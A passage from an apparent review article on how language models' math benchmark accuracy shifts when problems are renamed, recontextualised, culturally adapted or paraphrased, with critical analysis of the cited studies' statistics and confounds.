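| Random string | xcQ7h2ZfRw9v | qzxwvtnp |

This is a much bigger change than replacing x with y, as *MathRobust-LV* does. A descriptive name can even help, because it repeats what the variable stands for.

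Each of 18 models answered every seed and every variant once. A language model then graded the answers, using a strict rubric for the 803 proof problems and a more lenient one, based mainly on the final answer, for the 248 calculations. The table gives the accuracy drops for seven of the models, and its last row gives averages computed from the paper's results for all 18.

| Model | Seeds solved (%) | Drop: descriptive | Drop: unrelated | Drop: misleading | Drop: random string |
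|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| o3 | 51.5 | −1.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | −1.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average of all 18 | 28.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The drops are small but consistent. Misleading names and random strings lowered the accuracy of all 18 models, and unrelated names lowered it for 17. Chance alone would have raised some of these scores and lowered others. Descriptive names had much less effect, and four models did slightly better with them.

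The descriptive variants also help rule out faulty renaming as the main cause. The same program made all four styles, so a mistake such as replacing the article "a" should affect them about equally, but the average drop was 0.8 points with descriptive names and 3.2 with random strings. Descriptive names may make problems easier, which would hide some of the damage from faulty renaming, but most of the drop with random strings probably comes from the names themselves.

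In some failures, the model seems to have given up rather than mixed up the variables. Hao and colleagues counted how often a model that had solved the seed gave a very short answer to the variant, meaning one under 200 characters or under a quarter of the length of its earlier solution. Such answers made up 63% of Claude Opus 4's flips with misleading names and 26% of those with random strings, but at most 2% in the other two styles. They were uncommon for most models.

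### Easier problems and a newer model

Hao and colleagues repeated the test on 159 of the harder MATH problems with six models. Accuracy fell in all 12 reported combinations of model and naming style. The largest drop was 21.4 points, for GPT-4.1 nano with random strings.

On ALG514, a set of algebra word problems much closer to the baker problem, one model solved 93.6% of the seeds, 90.9% of the variants with unrelated names and 89.3% of those with random strings. With unrelated names, it failed 24 problems it had solved as seeds and solved 10 it had failed. With random strings, those counts were 35 and 13. The loss rates, as shares of the seeds it had solved, are therefore only about 5% and 7%.

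The 18 models in the main test are now all more than a year old, so the 2026 version of the paper adds a newer one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 Putnam problems. Its score fell by 3.5 points with descriptive names, 4.7 with unrelated ones, 8.1 with misleading ones and 11.8 with random strings. The drops are in the expected order, but the numbers are rough. Some calls returned no usable answer, which left 85 to 87 pairs per style, so the 11.8-point drop is a net loss of 10 problems. By the paper's paired test, only the random-string drop is clearly larger than chance would produce, but it shows that newer models can still be sensitive to names.

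### How much of the loss rate is chance

The loss rates on PutnamGAP look far worse than the drops. Pooled over all 18 models, the loss rates are 30.0% for descriptive names, 33.6% for unrelated names, and 35.7% each for misleading names and random strings. On these figures, renaming variables makes a model miss about a third of the problems it had solved.

But a model often gives different answers to the same question on different runs. If it has a 50% chance of solving a problem, it will solve the seed and miss an identical copy a quarter of the time. This would count as a flip even though the text is the same.

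The gains suggest how often the models lose a problem by chance. Out of every 1,000 attempts, the models solved about 283 seeds. With random strings they lost about 101 of these, but the average drop was only 3.2 points, or 32 problems, so they must have gained about 69 that they had missed before. A random string is unlikely to make a problem easier, so the models could probably have solved most of those 69 in their seed form on another try. Two runs of an unchanged problem produce as many losses as gains on average, so at least 69 of the 101 losses would be expected without any renaming. At most 32 losses, or about 11% of the seeds solved, can then be attributed to the new names. With descriptive names, the same calculation gives about 85 losses and 77 gains, so at most about 3% of the seeds solved were lost because of the names.

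The paper's own example, a 1938 question about a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, shows the problem more directly. It asks what shape has the greatest volume for a given surface area. The letters r, h and S appear only in the reference solution, not in the question, so the four "renamed" versions are identical to the seed. Any flip on this problem comes from variation in the model's answer or in the grading. Hao and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,051 questions are like this. Scoring such questions separately would give a useful control.

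A better control would be to ask every model every seed twice and count the flips. The paper does not do this, but it does report three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 87 seeds, in which the model solved 38, 38 and 35. These totals don't show whether the first two runs solved the same 38 problems. The reruns also left out the renamed variants.

Part of the next experiment measures repetition, but only on variants. The researchers gave four models a sample of their flips again, with the same renamed text and no help, and the models solved 108 of 442 (24%) on this second try. Measuring how much the renaming contributed to the remaining failures would require giving the models the matching seeds again too.

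The results on ALG514 also suggest that much of the loss rate on PutnamGAP is chance. The drops were about the same size on both datasets, but the loss rates on ALG514 were only 5% and 7%. The model solved nearly all of these easier problems, so its results had little room to vary between runs. The loss rate of a third on PutnamGAP therefore probably overstates the share of problems that a model can no longer solve once the variables are renamed, so the drop is the safer measure here.

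### Starting the model off with part of a solution

Hao and colleagues also tried to find out why models fail on renamed problems. For each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini), they took up to 30 variants per naming style that the model had failed after solving the seed. Each model retried these variants alone, with the opening of an expert solution, and with the opening of its own successful solution to the seed. Both openings used the variant's new names.

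The openings normally stop after the first displayed equation, and a filter cuts them earlier if they contain the answer or words such as "therefore". For the buoy problem, an expert opening would identify which name stands for the radius and which for the altitude, then give the formula for the surface area, leaving the model to complete the solution.

| Naming style | Solved with the variant alone (%) | With the expert's opening (%) | With the model's own opening (%) |
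|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 26.7 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| Unrelated | 22.8 | 41.3 | 30.7 |
| Misleading | 24.8 | 37.6 | 30.1 |
| Random string | 23.6 | 35.3 | 22.7 |

The expert's opening helped in every style. In matched comparisons, the model solved 90 variants with the expert's opening that it missed without help, and missed 28 that it solved without help. The expert's openings were shorter on average than the model's own, so length does not explain the benefit. GPT-4o mini, however, did better with its own opening in all four styles, though the samples were small.

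Hao and colleagues conclude that failures caused by renaming are often repairable, more so than failures on the variants that change the answer. This fits the numbers, but it is much less clear that the expert's opening repairs the link between names and roles. If that link were the main problem, the model's own opening should have helped too, since it also shows how the new names fit into a correct solution, but it made little difference. When the researchers read 12 pairs of cases, they found that the expert's openings supplied hints such as the general form of the answer or a good choice of coordinates. These would help with almost any hard problem, whatever its variables are called. Giving models the same openings on seeds they had missed would show whether renamed problems benefit more.

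A comparison of the written solutions has a similar weakness. The researchers replaced all variable names with common placeholders and measured how many words and symbols each variant's solution shared with the model's correct solution to the seed. In all 72 combinations of model and style, the overlap was greater for variants the model solved than for those it got wrong. But a wrong solution will usually differ from a right one more than two right ones differ from each other, so two runs on an unchanged problem would probably show the same pattern.

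A small trial with o3 tested the role of variable names more directly. On 100 problems with random strings as variable names, o3 solved 48 with the usual instructions and 58 when a short hint told it to change the variables back to clear, standard symbols. It solved 53 with a longer instruction that also required a written summary of the changes. The hint may well help, but the sample is small, and the 10-point gain is about twice the drop that random strings caused for o3 on the full benchmark.

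### Renaming in formal proof

Lean checks proofs automatically, so tests that use it do not depend on a language model's grading. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) uses the Natural Number Game, a series of exercises that teaches Lean through proofs of basic facts about the natural numbers. Li renamed the game's identifiers and compared how well models could prove the results in the original and renamed versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were less accurate on the renamed version. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Li classes as reasoning models, kept the same accuracy, although all the models took longer.

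This is a harder test than replacing x with n, because identifiers in Lean include the names of theorems as well as variables, and a theorem's name often indicates its content. For example, the theorem that a + b = b + a is called add_comm, for "addition is commutative". Without such names, a model has to read the theorem statements to find out which ones it can use. Some models remained just as accurate, which is good evidence that they did not need the familiar names, at least for elementary proofs. The longer times suggest that the names had reduced the work involved.

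Olejniczak and colleagues tested Lean provers on a broader range of changes. They started from 488 formal problems and made 5,726 equivalent versions, each with a computer-checked proof of equivalence to its seed. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 78.4% of the seeds in one half of the set and 71.1% of randomly chosen variants. In the other half, its success rate fell from 61.7% to 59.7%. Broken variants cannot explain these drops. Chance also has much less influence than in a single run, since each text got 64 attempts in total.

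But these drops don't isolate the effect of renaming, because the researchers renamed variables and hypotheses in only about a fifth of the candidate variants, and always alongside another change, such as reordering or rearranging a formula. They do not report those variants separately. They also point out that a model can be unaffected by names and still be sensitive to other equivalent ways of writing a statement.

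### Models built to ignore names

A standard language model learns a separate numerical representation for each symbol, so x and n are different inputs. Işık and Li argue that more varied training data or better prompts therefore cannot guarantee that variable names make no difference. They designed a model for which they can prove that the names make no difference.

The model processes one copy of the text for each interchangeable name. In each copy, that name has one special mark and all the other names share another. For the equation n = 4x + 12, the copy for x reads "other = 4·this + 12" and the copy for n reads "this = 4·other + 12". The model applies the same calculations and learned parameters to every copy. It shares information between the copies by averaging them, but at each place where a name occurs, it keeps the result from that name's own copy.

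Renaming x to y and n to m produces the same two copies. Swapping x and n produces them in the opposite order, which doesn't change an average. The output is therefore always the same apart from the new names. In symbols, M(f(t)) = f(M(t)), where M is the model, t is a text and f is a renaming.

For models without this guarantee, Işık and Li use a score called alpha-covariance. They give a model several renamings of one problem, change the names in its answers back, and count the different answers that remain. With P versions and U different answers, the score is

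1 − (U − 1)/(P − 1).

For ten versions of a problem, the score is 1 if they all lead to the same answer, 1 − 3/9 (about 0.67) if they lead to four different answers, and 0 if all ten answers differ. The score measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time still gets a 1.

Işık and Li tested their model on copying sequences and on two kinds of logic problem, on one of which it outperformed GPT-5.2. They did not test it on word problems, where it would be harder to apply. Someone has to specify which symbols are interchangeable, which is easy in a logical formula, but in English the letter "a" may be a variable in one sentence and an article in the next.

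## Context substitution

Context substitution keeps a problem's variables and numbers and replaces the story around them, as when Kirtane and colleagues change "4 dogs" to "4 books". Researchers differ in how much of the story they replace. In one GSM8K problem, Lisa and Peter sell chocolate bars door to door. Lisa sells three and a half boxes and Peter sells four and a half. They sell 64 bars in total, so each box holds 64 ÷ 8 = 8 bars. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) adapts this problem to Pakistan. The table shows three smaller changes to the problem, followed by the Pakistani version.

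| What changes | The new story |
|---|---|
| Names | Amy and Paul sell chocolate bars door to door |
| Objects | Lisa and Peter sell candles door to door |
| Setting | Lisa and Peter unpack light bulbs in a warehouse |
| Culture | Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell sai bhaji, a dish of spinach and lentils, door to door |

### What a new story tests

A solver can choose an operation because the relations in the problem require it, or because it usually works in similar stories. School problems about bakers, bags and leftover rolls often end in a subtraction and a division. A model that has read many of them might subtract and divide in the problem with 40 rolls without working out the equation. Far fewer problems are about librarians filling shelves. If the model solves the baker's problem but not the librarian's, it may have relied on the operations it associates with rolls and bags.

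Context substitution keeps the sentence structure, so shortcuts based on phrasing still work. A model that subtracts whenever a problem contains "has 12 left" would do equally well on the original and the reworded version. The method therefore tests associations with the story, but not with the phrasing.

Kirtane and colleagues tested context substitution alone in one small trial. They changed a problem about Denali and Nate walking dogs into one about them cataloguing books in a library, and gave 16 models each version five times. On average, the models solved the dog version in 56% of attempts and the library version in 40%. Llama 3.1-405B fell from five correct answers to none, while Llama 3.1-70B rose from two to five.

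Such large reversals are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from a single problem, and the rewriting changed more than the nouns. In the seed problem, Denali and Nate are "paid for each dog", so the ratio of their pay follows from the number of dogs. The library version compares their "work" instead, so the reader has to assume that every book takes the same amount of work.

### When the story carries some of the mathematics

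Changing the objects in a counting problem can change the answer, because the objects determine which arrangements count as different. If a rewriter turns four identical balls and two labelled boxes into four people and two rooms, the answer changes from 5 to 16. The balls can go into the boxes in 5 ways, because only the number in the first box matters, and it can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The people can go into the rooms in 16 ways, because each person has two choices and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. In general, n identical objects can go into k labelled boxes in C(n + k − 1, k − 1) ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n different objects, the number is kⁿ.

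Some probability problems keep the same answer when people replace the balls. If each of four balls is equally likely to land in either of two boxes, independently of the others, the chance of two in each is 6/16, or 3/8. The chance is also 3/8 for people choosing rooms at random. But the ball version may be harder, because a solver can mistakenly treat the 5 arrangements as equally likely and answer 1/5. These cases matter for *MathRobust-LV*, since 56.5% of the seeds that Kirtane and colleagues took from outside MATH are about counting and probability.

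It also matters whether the objects can be divided, as with the baker's bags and the heating oil. Chocolate bars come in pieces, but sai bhaji is a stew, so a reader has to guess that "64 Sai bhaji" means 64 portions. The intended answer is still 8, but the text is less clear.

A new context can also change the answer if its quantities can't be pooled like the original ones. Two sacks with 5 and 7 kilograms of flour hold 12 kilograms together, enough for 3 batches of bread that take 4 kilograms each. But two ribbons of 5 and 7 metres yield only two 4-metre lengths, because the leftover pieces of 1 and 3 metres don't join into a third. The book collectors' problem failed for a similar reason, since a signed copy does not add to a count of first editions. Times add up in some contexts but not in others. A typist who needs 6 minutes per letter takes 18 minutes to type three letters, but three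 eggs that need 6 minutes each can boil together in 6 minutes.

Some problems depend on a number that the text never states, such as how many legs an animal has. One GSM8K problem asks how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have in total. The answer is 20 + 8 + 20 = 48. In the version for Somalia by Karim and colleagues, the animals became maroodi, shabeel and gorgor, the Somali words for elephant, leopard and vulture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took gorgor to mean giraffe, so it counted four legs for each instead of two and answered 68, though its arithmetic was correct.

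Changing the units can also change the answer, because conversion factors differ. Four feet of ribbon make eight 6-inch pieces, but 4 metres make 66 pieces of 6 centimetres, with some left over. In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace names, currencies and units while leaving all values alone. That instruction is safe only if the problem needs no conversion between units, so the human check that followed had to catch the problems that did.

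Family relations can affect the answer in the same way. In another GSM8K problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary getaway, with plane tickets at $5,000 each and three nights in a hotel at $1,800 a night. The reference answer counts two tickets, so the total is $10,000 + $5,400 = $15,400. Karim and colleagues replaced the wife with a brother-in-law for Pakistan and a father-in-law for the Solomon Islands. GPT-4o then counted one ticket and answered $10,400, which they treat as a failure to understand non-Western families. But the original problem implies a second ticket because couples customarily celebrate an anniversary together. Someone who gives a father-in-law a holiday may well stay at home. The word "they" later in the problem suggests two travellers, but one ticket is a reasonable reading, so this variant is at best ambiguous.

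Numbers can also become unrealistic. If one oak is 60 years old and another is four times as old, the second is 240. If the oaks are replaced with teachers, the answer is still 240, but a reader would suspect a misprint. Changing the currency often has this effect, because a normal price in dollars may be absurd in another currency. Karim and colleagues kept a price of 0.1 per cubic foot for filling a pool but changed dollars to Haitian gourdes. GPT-4o treated 0.1 as 1 and answered 120 instead of 12. They suggest this happened because the model rarely sees gourde prices with decimals. This is plausible, but the seed's "$.1" had also become "HTG .1", with a space before the decimal point, so the new format may have contributed.

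### Replacing only the names

Names are the safest part of a story to change, but changing them can make pronouns ambiguous. If Tom and Anna become Sam and Alex, the reader may no longer know who "she" is. As long as the pronouns stay clear, the mathematics is unchanged, and the new names should hardly affect a good solver.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested this on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems and variants. They replaced the characters' names with randomly chosen ones in 341 pairs and changed only the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars" or "60%" to "60 percent". They tested three small open models, setting each to always choose the most likely next word so that repeated runs give the same answer. They then examined the models' internals to find the source of the failures. The table shows the main results.

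| Model | Flips with new names (%) | Flips with new number formats (%) | First layer where predictions differ: flips / other pairs | Flips repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 9.1 / 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 13.0 / 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 17.2 / 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

These percentages are shares of all pairs, including those whose seed the model missed. The loss rates among solved seeds must therefore be higher, but Han and colleagues do not report how many seeds the models solved. They also do not report gains, where a model missed the seed but solved the reworded problem, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy drop. Fixed word choice removes the randomness between runs, but when a model is close to the border between a right and a wrong answer, almost any change to the text can turn a right answer wrong or a wrong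 answer right.

The rates for number formats are surprisingly high. Only a solved seed can flip, so Mistral's rate of 63.1% means it solved at least that share of the seeds in that group. If it solved 75%, changing "$5" to "5 dollars" would have made it fail 84% of those. The new format may have changed how the model wrote its answers. An evaluation program that accepts "18" but not "18 dollars" would then mark some correct answers as wrong, and the paper does not describe how its program handled units. This problem is less likely to affect the name-swap figures.

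### Looking for the failure inside the model

These models process text in 28 or 32 layers. Each layer revises the numbers that represent the text, and after the last layer the model converts them into a prediction of the next word. A method called the logit lens does this conversion after every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Han and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the top predictions for the seed and the variant differed.

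In pairs that flipped, the predictions diverged about two layers earlier on average than in the others. This difference is larger than chance would produce, but it predicts individual flips poorly. Given one flipped pair and one other pair, picking the one that diverged earlier would identify the flip only 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A second measure, how often the gap between the two sets of predictions grows from one layer to the next, did best on Mistral, where it would identify the flip 68% of the time.

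Activation patching goes further by intervening in the calculation. While the model processes the variant, the researchers replace its internal numbers for the changed words with those from the seed, one layer at a time, and check whether the correct answer returns. For Llama-3, it returned in 43 of 60 flips. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama-3's failures pass through a narrow stretch of the model, while those of Mistral and Qwen are spread over many layers and components.

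The Llama-3 result is good evidence that the changed words caused those failures, though it doesn't show why. The results near zero are harder to interpret. If the seed and the variant have the same length, replacing every changed word at the very start gives the model the seed again, so the correct answer should return. But a new name or number format can change the length of the text so that the positions no longer line up, which may partly explain the near-zero results. The best attempt at repair corrected only 27 of 222 flips in Llama-3, and none corrected more than 7.2% in the other two models.

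All three models were small and already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Han and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

### Moving GSM8K to other countries

Cultural adaptation changes more of the story. Language models now often do this rewriting, and they may swap foods and festivals without making the rest of the story fit. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) examines this problem by tracing what happened to each cultural detail in 1,260 adapted translations by three leading models. Because translation also changes the language, studies that stay in English give a cleaner test of context.

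Karim and colleagues adapted 1,198 GSM8K problems to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They built on Apple's GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates and has a condition that changes only the names. GPT-4o marked the cultural details, the team corrected its work, and a program replaced the details using a list for each country. Names occur in 87% of the problems, currency signs in 32% and foods in 11%, so many of the variants differ from the original problems only in names and currency.

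The researchers gave 14 models every problem three times and counted a problem as solved only if all three answers were right. Accuracy fell in all 84 combinations of model and country, by between 0.3 and 6.3 points. The average drop was smallest for Haiti, at 1.8 points, and largest for Pakistan and Somalia, at 2.5. The table shows results for five of the models on the Somali set.

| Model | Seeds solved (%) | Problems lost | Problems gained | Accuracy drop |
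|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 24 | 14 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 35 | 22 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94 | 41 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 92 | 75 | 20 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 64 | 185 | 114 | 5.9 |

Flips can be misleading if gains aren't counted too. Llama 3.1-8B lost 185 problems but gained 114, a net loss of 71, or about 9% of the seeds it had solved. If Llama-3-8B had gains in the same proportion in the name-swap test, its 23.5% of flips would amount to a drop of only about 9 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost far fewer problems, but it lost five times as many as it gained, which is clearer evidence that the new text made problems harder for it.

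Broken variants, such as the one about the father-in-law's holiday, probably explain part of these drops, but they can't easily explain all of Mistral Large's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost at most 28 problems in any country, so few variants can have had a changed answer, unless Claude often still gave the original answer to those problems.

Spacing is a more awkward problem. In one seed, Christina plans ".75" of a gift bag for each friend she invites, because she expects "1/4" of them to stay away. She invites 16, so she needs 12 bags. In the version for Suriname, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first reduced the 16 guests to 12, then took 0.75 of those and got 9 bags. The Surinamese text also prints ". 75" and "1 / 4" with extra spaces, apparently because the program split the text into pieces and rejoined them. The new story may have led the model to use different operations, which is what context substitution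 should detect. But if number formats matter as much as Han and colleagues found, some of the drop may come from the spaces and not from the culture. Adding the same spaces to the seeds would separate the two effects.

Karim and colleagues also suggest that familiarity with a culture can help. Mistral Saba, which the company Mistral trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia, lost only 0.3 points on the Pakistani problems. But it also lost only 0.3 points on the Haitian problems, where its training gave it no obvious advantage. Its largest drop, for Moldova, was 1.3 points, or 16 problems. Differences this small are weak evidence for the familiarity explanation.

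Tomar and colleagues adapted all 1,319 GSM8K test problems to India, China, Japan, Korea and a mixture of African countries, then tested six open models with five different prompts. The largest average drop in accuracy was 13 points, for Llama 3.1-8B on the African version. Most of that drop came from one prompt, where accuracy fell from 77% to 33%, and without it the average drop is 5 points. On the seed problems, Gemma 2-9B solved 9% with one prompt and 75% with another, which suggests trouble with the required answer format more than with arithmetic.

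The prompt that gave one worked example without asking for step-by-step reasoning produced no such collapses. With it, accuracy fell in 28 of 30 combinations of model and region, by 2.5 points on average. Karim and colleagues found similar averages with a different set of countries and their own rewriting program, which makes it more likely that there is a small real effect. However, the models in both studies date from early 2025 or before.

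One example changes little more than a name. Jim watches television for 2 hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week, which makes 36 hours in four weeks. Mixtral, an older Mistral model, answered this correctly. When Jim became Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, it left out "three times a week" every time and answered 8 or 12. The researchers chose this example because the model failed on it, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. Still, the same omission under five different names is hard to attribute to chance. Mixtral may have memorized the problem about Jim from its training data.

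### People and puzzles with the same structure

Kirtane and colleagues expected accuracy not to drop because the reasoning stays the same. Psychologists have tested a similar expectation on people using isomorphs, puzzles with different stories but the same possible positions and moves.

The best-known set comes from the Tower of Hanoi, in which three disks of different sizes sit on three pegs. The solver moves one disk at a time to reach a given arrangement. Only the top disk on a peg may move, and it may not go onto a smaller disk. In the isomorph called Monster Change, three monsters of different sizes each hold a globe, and a move changes the size of one globe. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe, and no monster may change its globe to the size of a larger monster's globe. The monsters correspond to the disks, with the largest monster matching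 the smallest disk, and the globe sizes correspond to the pegs.

Hayes and Simon found in 1977 that people solved the disk puzzle in under two minutes on average but needed about half an hour for Monster Change, according to Lewis and Spoor's *Thinking With a Mouse* (1993). In a third version, Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to each other instead of resizing them. Monster Change took about twice as long as Monster Move, according to Kotovsky and Kushmerick's *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (1991). They also report that Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of isomorphs in 1985 and found a ratio of up to 16 to 1 between the hardest and the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

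Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to memory. To check a move in Monster Move, a person compares globes that already exist, but in Monster Change they have to imagine a globe at its new size and remember that size while comparing it with another. The rules of Monster Change are also harder to remember. People spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished every version quickly and at about the same speed, so the story mainly affected how hard the puzzle was to grasp.

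Lewis and Spoor put more weight on everyday knowledge. People know from experience how objects move, but objects don't normally change size on command, so the results of a size change are harder to picture. Students who could change the globes on a screen solved the puzzle in about half the time it took those working on paper. The paper group had only six people, but the result fits the idea that seeing each change helps.

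These experiments show that problems with the same structure can differ in difficulty, even for people who can solve all of them. An accuracy drop after context substitution is therefore not necessarily a weakness peculiar to language models. But the size of the human effect doesn't carry over to word problems. Monster Change replaces the rules and the action, and its solver has to plan several moves ahead. Changing rolls to books keeps the rules and the action the same and requires no such planning, and the reader can look back at the text.

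The human results are solution times, while the model studies count correct answers. A person who finds the library version harder may still solve it by reading it twice, and a model may solve it by writing a longer solution. Giving people both versions of each problem and recording their times and answers would show whether a rewriter had kept the difficulty the same.

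## Full rewriting with fixed variables

Full rewriting with fixed variables gives a problem a new story and new sentences but keeps its numbers and variable names. Kirtane and colleagues illustrate it by turning "Harry has x dogs" into "Oscar sold x books". It is easy to confuse with context substitution, which changes the story but keeps the sentence structure, and with plain paraphrase, which rewords the same story.

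| | Same sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same story | Seed problem: A baker has 40 rolls. She fills 4 bags with x rolls each and has 12 rolls left. Find x. | Plain paraphrase: After a baker put x of her 40 rolls into each of 4 bags, 12 were still on the tray. What is x? |
| New story | Context substitution: A librarian has 40 books. She fills 4 shelves with x books each and has 12 books left. Find x. | Full rewriting: From a crate of 40 tulip bulbs, a gardener planted 4 equal rows, and 12 bulbs were still in the crate afterwards. If x is the number of bulbs in each row, what is x? |

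*Coherence and Diversity through Noise* (2023), a paper on making question variants for online teaching, makes the same distinction between changes to people and objects and changes to sentence structure. But it calls both paraphrasing, so readers can't always tell from a method's name which of the two it changes.

The librarian's problem still contains the familiar cue "has 12 books left", but the gardener's problem gives the same fact without it. Full rewriting therefore tests whether a model can find the equation 40 − 4x = 12 in sentences it is less likely to have seen. Since x stays the same, a new letter can't cause a failure, but the new story could. Finding the cause would therefore require giving the model all four versions in the table.

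This freedom also makes full rewriting harder to check. For plain paraphrases, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tells the rewriting model to keep all numbers, units, conditions, people and objects, and a program then rejects any text whose numbers differ from the seed's. A full rewriting has to break the rule about people and objects. *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, uses a check that still works when the story changes. A language model translates the rewritten text back into a formal description, and a solver calculates the answer from that description and compares it with the original answer.

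### Changes that keep the answer but not the difficulty

Rewriting a whole problem involves choosing the order of the facts, how much to spell out and how much detail to include. The table shows four such choices, with the story kept the same to isolate each change. The answer is always (8 + 4) × 7 = 84.

| Version | Text | Effect on the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Ben reads 8 pages a day. Ann reads 4 pages a day more than Ben. How many pages does Ann read in a week? | |
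| Facts reordered | Ann reads 4 pages a day more than Ben. Ben reads 8 pages a day. How many pages does Ann read in a week? | Slightly harder: the first fact is no use until the second is known |
| Implicit condition made explicit | Ben reads 8 pages a day. Ann reads 4 pages a day more than Ben. How many pages does Ann read in a week of 7 days? | Easier: the text supplies the 7 |
| Added length | Ben reads on the bus and gets through 8 pages a day. Ann, who prefers to read in bed, reads 4 pages a day more than Ben. How many pages does Ann read in a week? | Slightly harder: there are more details to set aside |
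| Roles swapped | Ben reads 8 pages a day, which is 4 fewer than Ann. How many pages does Ann read in a week? | Harder: "fewer" suggests subtraction, but the solver has to add |

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) tested the first of these changes by reordering the facts in GSM8K problems. The models' errors came mainly from using the numbers in the order they appeared. For GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the gap between seeds and variants was wider on longer problems and problems with more steps. Reordering can also change the answer if the text describes events in sequence. A baker who sells half of her 40 rolls and then eats 4 has 16 left, but she has 18 left if she eats the 4 first.

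Spelling out a condition can make a problem far easier. In one GSM8K problem, Jenna has 4 roommates, they split a monthly electricity bill of $100 equally, and the question is how much each roommate pays per year. Jenna pays too, so the answer is $1,200 ÷ 5 = $240. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Paraphrase and Solve* that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly in only 15% of attempts and usually gave $300, which leaves Jenna out. When the problem was reworded to state that Jenna shares an apartment with 4 other people, the model was right 95% of the time.

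The effect of length is harder to isolate, because longer texts usually contain more information. In one variant by Kirtane and colleagues, the lottery problem about logarithms is about 50% longer than the seed, and the sum is written as a formula with six new letters. Qwen3-4B solved the seed but missed the variant, finding two valid sets of numbers instead of four. The length, the formula or chance could each explain the error.

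Swapping the roles works for differences but not for percentages. If Ben reads 8 pages and Ann reads 10, Ann reads 25% more than Ben, but Ben reads 20% fewer than Ann, so keeping the 25 would change the answer. Even when the answer stays the same, a model that subtracts whenever "fewer" appears gets the swapped version wrong, answering (8 − 4) × 7 = 28. The swap is therefore useful for detecting that shortcut, but a poor choice for a teacher who wants two equally hard versions of an exam.

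### What happens when researchers reword the sentences

Kirtane and colleagues tested this family separately on only one problem, so most of the evidence on new sentences comes from plain paraphrases. Some early work used paraphrases to improve models. In *Math Word Problem Solving by Generating Linguistic Variants of Problem Statements*, Raiyan, Faiyaz and colleagues (2023) had a program solve several variants of a problem and choose the most common solution. Training on variants and voting this way made the program more accurate and robust. Their dataset, ParaMAWPS, mixes paraphrases with adversarial and inverse variants, so a score on the whole set doesn't measure the effect of paraphrase alone.

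*GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes eight variants of every GSM8K test problem. One is a rephrasing, and others change the numbers or the operations. GPT-4 wrote the rephrasings, and human reviewers accepted 97.5% without correction. Most of the 25 models tested did about as well on the rephrased problems as on the originals, or slightly better. But many of the rephrasings may have been too mild to affect accuracy. In the paper's example, "per day" becomes "daily" and the facts stay in the same order.

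Rephrasing made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on a sample of 120 problems. The model solved 89 seeds and 87 rephrased versions. When it took a vote among five answers, it solved 92 seeds and 97 rephrased versions.

Some problems became solvable only after rephrasing. One asks how old Adam will be in eight years, given that Duncan is 60 and that eight years ago he was twice as old as Adam was four years ago. Duncan was 52 eight years ago, so Adam was 26 four years ago, is 30 now and will be 38 in eight years. MetaMath-Mistral, a small model trained for mathematics, set up the wrong equation for the original version and answered 34. It solved the rephrased version by working through the ages one at a time.

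Paraphrasing can greatly change a model's success rate on individual problems even when the average change is close to zero. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase GSM8K problems and then attempt each original problem and each paraphrase 40 times. The model's success rate rose by more than 25 percentage points on 11.7% of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 on 13%. With 40 attempts per version, chance alone would produce changes this large in fewer than 3% of cases, so the wording clearly affected the model's performance.

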